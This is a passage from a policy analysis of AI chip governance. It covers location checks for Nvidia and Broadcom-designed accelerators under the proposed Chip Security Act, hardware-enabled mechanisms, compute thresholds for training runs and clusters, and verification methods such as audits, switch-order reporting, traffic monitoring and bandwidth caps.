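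Nvidia went further on 30 November, announcing that cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software if they rent out its chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. It estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

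"Untested" is a fairer criticism, because a demonstration with a cooperative owner is weak evidence about what happens when a smuggler has the chip and months to tamper with it.

Foreign buyers may also distrust chips that report their location to an American agency, and some might buy from Huawei instead. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, replies that companies would hold the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But Huizenga's text allows Commerce to keep its own record of where the chips are and who uses them, so the worry about surveillance has some basis.

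Broadcom probably has less to lose from this distrust than Nvidia does, because its largest accelerator customers are American. But Google might lose some foreign cloud customers.

### Who would build it into a custom chip

Nvidia designs its chips, writes their firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware) and controls their keys, so it can add location checks largely on its own. For a custom accelerator, several companies would probably share the work:

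| Part | Job in a location check | Who would probably handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Key storage and signing circuits | Protect the secret key and sign replies | The customer specifies them and Broadcom lays them out |
| Key installation | Give each chip its own key and record the public half | Broadcom or the customer, when the chip is tested |
| Firmware | Receive the random number and return the signature | The customer |
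| Server and network | Connect the chip to the landmark | The customer or the data-centre operator |

Google seems to have much of this already. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet tracks the location of its TPUs across all its data centres to protect against theft and other security breaches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Google also makes its own security chip, Titan, which checks a server's firmware at start-up and gives the machine a cryptographic identity.

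Google can assume its own honesty when it builds a system to catch thieves, but a regulator's system has to work even if Google is dishonest. An outside body would therefore have to run the landmarks, and Google would need to be unable to copy the keys. Each key would also need to be in the TPU itself. If it were in a security chip on the server board, someone could leave the board in Singapore and move the TPU. Meta and OpenAI would have the same problem with MTIA and Jalapeño. Broadcom, which lays out the silicon, could tell a regulator whether an accelerator has a protected key of its own.

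### What could be ready in a year

If the president signs the defence bill in December 2026, Commerce's final rule is due by December 2027. A custom accelerator takes roughly 18 to 24 months to design, and major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years, according to Transformer. Even at 18 months, a chip started in January 2027 would not arrive until the middle of 2028. Any location checks or other mechanisms on the accelerators Broadcom plans to deliver in 2027 will therefore have to use circuits already in those chips.

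Firmware can be changed faster than hardware. IAPS estimated that Nvidia could introduce location checks in as little as six months, because its processors already contain the necessary key. Location checks for a custom accelerator with a protected key might take a similar amount of time, though its owner would have to write and test the firmware for far fewer chips, which raises the cost per chip. An accelerator without such a key would need audits or certification, which don't require changing the chip. The one-year deadline is therefore realistic as long as Commerce doesn't require pings for every accelerator.

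Huizenga's text also has a slower second stage. Commerce would assess stronger mechanisms within two years of enactment, and could require them up to two years after finishing the assessment. The requirement could come as late as December 2030, which leaves enough time for new silicon. It is less clear whether Commerce could use this power to require new silicon for location checks. The text says only that nothing in it directs the department to do so, and lawyers could dispute whether that forbids it.

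### Counters, expiring licences and guarantee processors

Some researchers want hardware that would also check or limit what a chip does. These proposals are all for hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in a chip, its firmware or its server that help check or enforce a rule.

An operation counter would record how much arithmetic a chip had done, so a regulator could compare the total with what a developer reported. H100s already have performance counters. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers reusing them the cheapest option but the weakest against cheating, because they were designed for debugging and firmware can access them.

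James Petrie, a compute security researcher at the Future of Life Institute, has designed a system of expiring licences. Thousands of small security blocks would be spread across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential logic. Each block has an allowance that falls as the chip computes. If the allowance reaches zero before a new cryptographic licence arrives, the block stops its piece of logic and the chip no longer works properly. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, which is less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

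A guarantee processor is a separate processor, housed in a tamper-proof enclosure, that all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through. It could count operations and enforce rules about them, and it would erase its secret keys if somebody broke into the enclosure. One enclosure is easier to protect than 10,000 scattered blocks, but a single successful attack defeats it. Ansari found no published estimate of how much a guarantee processor would slow the accelerator.

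Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms by maturity and finds that physical inspections are usable now and software-based location checks are a near-term prospect. Tamper-resistant counters, off-switches and guarantee processors still need research and development. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that enough chips would have them four years after that. If work started now, that would be between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Better AI tools might shorten development, but replacing the chips in the world's data centres would still take years.

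Broadcom would matter much more for these designs than for pings. Spreading 10,000 blocks through a chip's logic is part of the chip's physical design. A guarantee processor would sit between the accelerator and its external links, and Broadcom supplies much of the circuitry and packaging there. But its customers would have to agree, and they have little reason to want an off-switch in their own chips. Since the Chip Security Act doesn't direct Commerce to require one, a government that wanted off-switches would probably need a different law.

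### One security block for several customers

Broadcom could add a security block to the ready-made circuits it sells its customers. If Google, Meta and OpenAI all used this block, outside experts would have one design to examine instead of three. The same landmarks could ping all three companies' chips to check their locations.

The customers own their designs, though, and Google has little reason to replace security hardware it already trusts. A flaw in a shared block would also expose every customer at once, and if it was in the silicon, a software update might not fix it. Intel's SGX, a feature meant to protect data even from a computer's owner, is a discouraging precedent. Ansari lists several successful attacks on it, including Foreshadow and Plundervolt. Separate blocks would have their own flaws and get less scrutiny, but one attack would be less likely to work on all of them.

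An open-source block seems better than a proprietary Broadcom one. The guarantee-processor proposal recommends OpenTitan or Caliptra, both of which Google helped create. Anyone can inspect these designs, and a customer could take the same block to Marvell or MediaTek. Each customer could keep control of its own keys, while Broadcom would lay out the block correctly and record each chip's public key next to its serial number.

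### Audits or tracking

Many custom accelerators may not need location pings. Smugglers get Nvidia chips by exploiting long chains of server makers, distributors and resellers, but Google keeps most TPUs in its own data centres, where it can operate, repair and scrap them itself. That is close to what Huizenga's text requires of a company that certifies its own chips. A stolen TPU would probably also be less useful than a stolen H100, because it works best in a pod with Google's software.

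Random audits could check Google's certification cheaply. Suppose 1% of the 9,216 chips in an Ironwood pod, or about 92, are missing. An inspector who asks to see 300 chips chosen at random from Broadcom's delivery list has about a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). CSET found pings more cost-effective than inspections for AI chips in general, but a visit to a site with tens of thousands of TPUs costs very little per chip.

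Inspections should be unannounced. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Act requires only "periodic" audits, which could give a company time to move chips before the auditors arrive.

The case for relying on audits is weaker when Google doesn't keep the TPUs. The Anthropic racks, for example, are owned by one company, housed at a site run by another and used by a third. If the same companies set up similar racks abroad, it might be hard to find a single company that controlled operation, repair and disposal throughout. The racks could also change hands when the five-year lease ends, or sooner if Anthropic stops paying.

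Commerce could accept certification and surprise audits for accelerators that one company owns and operates, and require pings where the owner and operator are different companies. Huizenga's text would permit this, because the requirements can vary by company. Leased chips should ideally have a protected key from the start, even if they are first used in the United States, where the Act doesn't apply. A rack that Broadcom delivers in 2027 could be on the second-hand market in 2032, when it will be too late to add a key.

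## Applying compute thresholds to clusters and their networks

A regulator can know where an accelerator is without knowing how much computing it does or how many others it works with. Laws on advanced AI address this with compute thresholds, which are amounts of computation or computing capacity above which a legal duty applies. A threshold for a training run is based on all the arithmetic that goes into making a model, while a threshold for a cluster is based on how fast a group of connected chips could work, whatever the owner uses it for.

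Training compute is measured in FLOP, which are single floating-point operations such as additions or multiplications. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and includes later fine-tuning in the total. Performing 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $200 million at Google's list price of $2.70 an hour for a v6e chip, assuming the chips reach 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

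Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains why governments use compute thresholds even though compute is a crude measure. Governments would prefer to regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but they often learn about those only after a model has been trained or deployed. Developers can estimate compute before training, and a threshold spares companies that train small models extra paperwork. Belfield puts GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU's threshold and below California's.

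A cluster threshold gives an earlier warning, because the government learns who could carry out a large training run before anyone starts one.

### The 2023 cluster test

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had both kinds of threshold. Developers had to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Owners had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that met three conditions:

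- its machines were in a single data centre
- a network of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them
- its theoretical maximum speed for AI training was 10²⁰ operations per second

The test included the network condition because accelerators can train a model together only if they can exchange results quickly. Without that condition, the test would also have covered buildings full of machines that worked mostly separately.

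In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on their plans for the next six months. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) raised the network threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the reference to a single data centre. BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

The proposal also specified speeds "without sparsity". Some chips can skip zeros in their calculations, and manufacturers often advertise the doubled speed this allows. It takes about 50,500 H100s to reach 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, but only half as many with it.

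President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code, and BIS never finished the rule. The closest thing to a federal cluster test is now the November 2026 rule on remote access, which sets a limit of 12 million TPP. That is about 67 times lower than the 2023 figure, if the 2023 figure refers to 8-bit operations.

### How many TPUs make a large cluster

Dividing 10²⁰ by Ironwood's peak 8-bit speed gives about 21,700 chips. The chip's 16-bit speed is half as high, at 2,307 trillion operations per second, according to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. The executive order didn't specify a number format, and the answer depends heavily on it:

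| Chip and number format | Peak operations per second | Chips needed for 10²⁰ | Pods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood, 16-bit | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 43,300 | 4.7 |
| Ironwood, 8-bit | 4.6 × 10¹⁵ | 21,700 | 2.4 |
| TPU 8t, 4-bit | 12.6 × 10¹⁵ | 7,900 | 0.8 |

The TPU 8t figures come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), which describes the chip as Google's "pre-training powerhouse". A pod has 9,600 of these chips, so a single pod would pass the 2023 test in 4-bit arithmetic, though developers may not be able to do a whole training run in 4-bit.

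Comparisons between generations have the same problem. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* says the 8t is about 2.8 times as powerful as Ironwood, which appears to compare 4-bit with 8-bit speed. Google says 4-bit arithmetic doubles the 8t's throughput, so at 8 bits it would be closer to 1.4 times as powerful. Oracle rates its Zettascale10 cluster at 16 zettaflops, or 160 times the 2023 threshold, but heise online's *Zettascale10* notes that this is also a 4-bit figure.

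A regulator could avoid most of this by writing the threshold in TPP, which multiplies speed by bit length. The 8t scores about 50,400 in either format. Otherwise the law has to name a format, and the regulator needs each chip's peak speed in that format. The design partner could supply that figure, but sources disagree about who the 8t's partner is. Hock Tan said Broadcom's chip was the 8i, whereas the analyst firm NAND Research pairs Broadcom with the 8t and MediaTek with the 8i. Tan is probably right, but a regulator should get written confirmation from both Broadcom and MediaTek.

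The network condition is ambiguous too. Ironwood has 100 gigabits per second of data-centre network bandwidth per chip, which meets the order's limit without exceeding it. But Google puts four chips in each machine, so each machine has 400. The order referred to machines, so 400 is probably the right figure.

### From a cluster to a training run

To work out how long a cluster needs to reach a training threshold, divide the threshold by the number of chips, their peak speed and their utilisation. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data. For 100,000 Ironwood chips doing 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation:

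10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 2.307 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.08 million seconds, or 12.5 days

Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Number format and utilisation | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 20% | 2.5 days | 25 days |
| 16-bit, 40% | 30 hours | 12.5 days |
| 8-bit, 40% | 15 hours | 6.3 days |
| 8-bit, 90% | 7 hours | 2.8 days |

Tom's Hardware cites the 90% figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimated it for TPUs running transformers, the usual design for language models. That seems very high for a large training run. In 2024, Meta reported about 40% for its Llama 3 model.

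A cluster test and a training threshold can cover different companies. One Ironwood pod has less than half the capacity needed to meet the 2023 cluster test, but a training run on it at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation would exceed the EU's threshold in two weeks and California's in about four and a half months.

Broadcom can help with only one number in this calculation, the peak speed. The operator knows how many chips a job used and for how long. Google Cloud has a tool that shows utilisation to customers who reserve large blocks of TPUs, so both Google and a customer such as Anthropic could know it. Only the developer is sure to know the number format.

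The developer can also estimate training compute without hardware data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, or piece of text, that the model reads. A model with 500 billion parameters that reads 33 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10²⁶ operations. If only some parameters are active for each token, only those count. An auditor could compare this estimate with one based on the operator's chip-hours and ask about any large gap.

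### Links within a pod, across a building and between sites

A large TPU cluster has three kinds of link. Each Ironwood chip exchanges data with its neighbours in a pod at 9.6 terabits per second over Google's own Inter-Chip Interconnect. Google joins the parts of a pod with optical circuit switches, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). These switches steer light from one fibre to another without reading the data it carries.

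Links across a data centre are much slower, at about a hundredth of that speed for Ironwood. Earlier TPUs used Google's general data-centre network for these links, while the 8t has a dedicated network called Virgo, which can join 134,000 chips. A third network, Jupiter, handles storage and connects sites for very large training runs (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026, *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric*). Google's software can use more than a million TPUs in one such run.

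Broadcom sells switch chips for all three jobs. Its Tomahawk 6 moves 102.4 terabits per second and went into volume production in March, as Broadcom (2026) announced. One chip can link 512 accelerators directly. Jericho 4 moves 51.2 terabits per second, and Broadcom designed it to join more than a million accelerators across several data centres.

An analyst quoted in Broadcom's announcement said two layers of Tomahawk 6 chips can connect 128,000 accelerators. At 200 gigabits per second for each connection, a chip has 512 ports. Each chip in the lower layer uses 256 ports for accelerators and 256 for the upper layer, so 512 lower-layer chips can serve 131,072 accelerators. The upper layer needs another 256 chips, for a total of 768. A network for 21,700 accelerators would need about 130 chips.

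Reliable market shares for switch chips are hard to find. The Next Platform's *The AI Datacenter Is Ravenous For 102.4 Tb/sec Ethernet Switch ASICs* describes Broadcom as the leader among companies that sell to any buyer, with heavy competition from Cisco and Nvidia, and SemiAnalysis' *Google Apollo* adds Marvell to the leading suppliers. Cisco announced its own 102.4-terabit chip, the G300, in February 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Cisco’s Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric* (2026). In May, Tom's Hardware expected Nvidia's competing switch to ship in volume in the second half of the year. Broadcom therefore probably leads in the newest generation by only months, and a rule on switches should cover all four companies. All four have their headquarters in the United States, which makes this easier.

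But a rule on Ethernet switches, the type Tomahawk belongs to, would miss the links inside a TPU pod. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* confirms that 8t pods also use a proprietary interconnect. A regulator who looked only at switch sales could miss a whole pod of 9,600 chips. Google has also worked to remove the top layer of ordinary switches from its data-centre networks, so it may buy fewer of them per accelerator than other companies. For TPUs, counting accelerators is better than counting switches.

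### Switch orders as an early sign

Switch sales are more useful for finding clusters of accelerators that Broadcom didn't help make. If a company connected Nvidia or AMD chips with Tomahawk switches, Broadcom would have a record of part of the cluster. It would also have that record early, because equipment makers order the switch chip before the customer accepts the finished switch (Sean, 2026, *AI Cluster Networking, Explained*).

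However, those equipment makers, such as Arista and Celestica, stand between Broadcom and the data centre, so Broadcom may not know where its chips end up. A reporting rule would have to cover the equipment makers as well.

Ordinary data centres also use these switches. TechPowerUp's *Broadcom Ships 25.6 Tbps Network Switch on 7 nm Chip* lists Google, Microsoft and Amazon as users of the older Tomahawk 4, which they needed for far more than AI. A regulator would learn almost nothing if Google ordered 130 Tomahawk 6 chips, while the same order from an unknown company with no cloud business would be worth asking about. Switch orders could therefore provide leads, but they are too ambiguous to trigger a legal duty by themselves.

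### Traffic as evidence of training

A running cluster's network traffic gives some idea of what the cluster is doing. In a typical training run, thousands of chips each work on part of the data, exchange gradients (corrections to the model), then start the next step. Siman-Tov and Singh describe this traffic as synchronised bursts that fill the links for less than a millisecond. A chatbot's users send their questions at irregular times, so serving them usually produces less regular traffic.

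Google already monitors its networks at this level of detail to find faults. The operator holds these records, and Broadcom would not normally see them even if it supplied the switch. Broadcom could make the records more trustworthy by having the switch chip sign its traffic counts, but an inspector would still need the operator to hand them over.

It is also unclear how well this would work against someone who wanted to hide a training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the most detailed treatment, describes it as difficult to classify a chip's work from outside measurements such as power use when the adversary is a government. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could learn what each kind of work looks like on that cluster. Catching a company that has filed a careless report should be easier.

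Scher and Thiergart also describe "compute accounting", in which an operator records what its chips did and shows that the unrecorded chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. A site with 100,000 Ironwood chips has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. At full 8-bit speed, 10²⁶ operations would take about 6 million chip-hours, so the operator would have to account for about 92% of the month's chip-hours to rule out a hidden run of that size within the month. For the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, it would have to account for more than 99%, which looks unrealistic on a site this large.

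The inspector then has to check the records. They can rerun a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, though such a data centre may be hard to find. Belfield also mentions a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with undeclared work, but the inspector learns nothing else about what it is computing.

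### Capping the bandwidth

A bandwidth cap would make large training runs impractical rather than detect them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry the text that a model reads and writes, but not the gradients that a large training run needs to exchange.

A hypothetical example shows how much more bandwidth training needs than sending text. If a model has a trillion parameters and two bytes of gradient for each, its gradients total 16 terabits. A group of 128 Ironwood chips can send that in 1.25 seconds at the normal 100 gigabits per second per chip. If a cap limits the whole group to 1 gigabit per second, sending it takes almost four and a half hours, and ten thousand such exchanges would take five years. Sending a million tokens of text per second, at four bytes each, would need only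 32 megabits per second.

The cap would hinder honest users. Loading a new model of that size would take hours, and video needs far more bandwidth than text. Google connects up to 1,152 TPU 8i chips in a pod because large models run faster that way, and groups of 128 would lose some of that speed.

Scher and Thiergart call this approach "especially promising" because it would probably need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips and continued monitoring, but no access to code. Google Cloud already offers TPUs in slices of 128, so Google could set up the groups itself. Inspectors would make sure that nobody reconnected the groups after the visit.

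Broadcom could make a cap harder to undo by building it into an accelerator or a switch chip. As with an off-switch, its customers would have to agree, and the new chips would take years to develop. A guarantee processor, which could control which other chips an accelerator communicates with, might be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready in under two years and then added to existing chips. That is near the fast end of the range Ansari cites. Most of the other methods Scher and Thiergart review need years of research first.

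Foreign buyers would also have a strong reason to choose Chinese switches if Broadcom could sell them only capped ones, whereas Broadcom would probably lose few customers over a duty to report sales. Chinese companies are developing replacements for American networking equipment, and Huawei already connects its own accelerators with its own hardware. A test that counts one building would miss the hardware linked to it at other sites, so reports should cover all the connected sites that a company uses.
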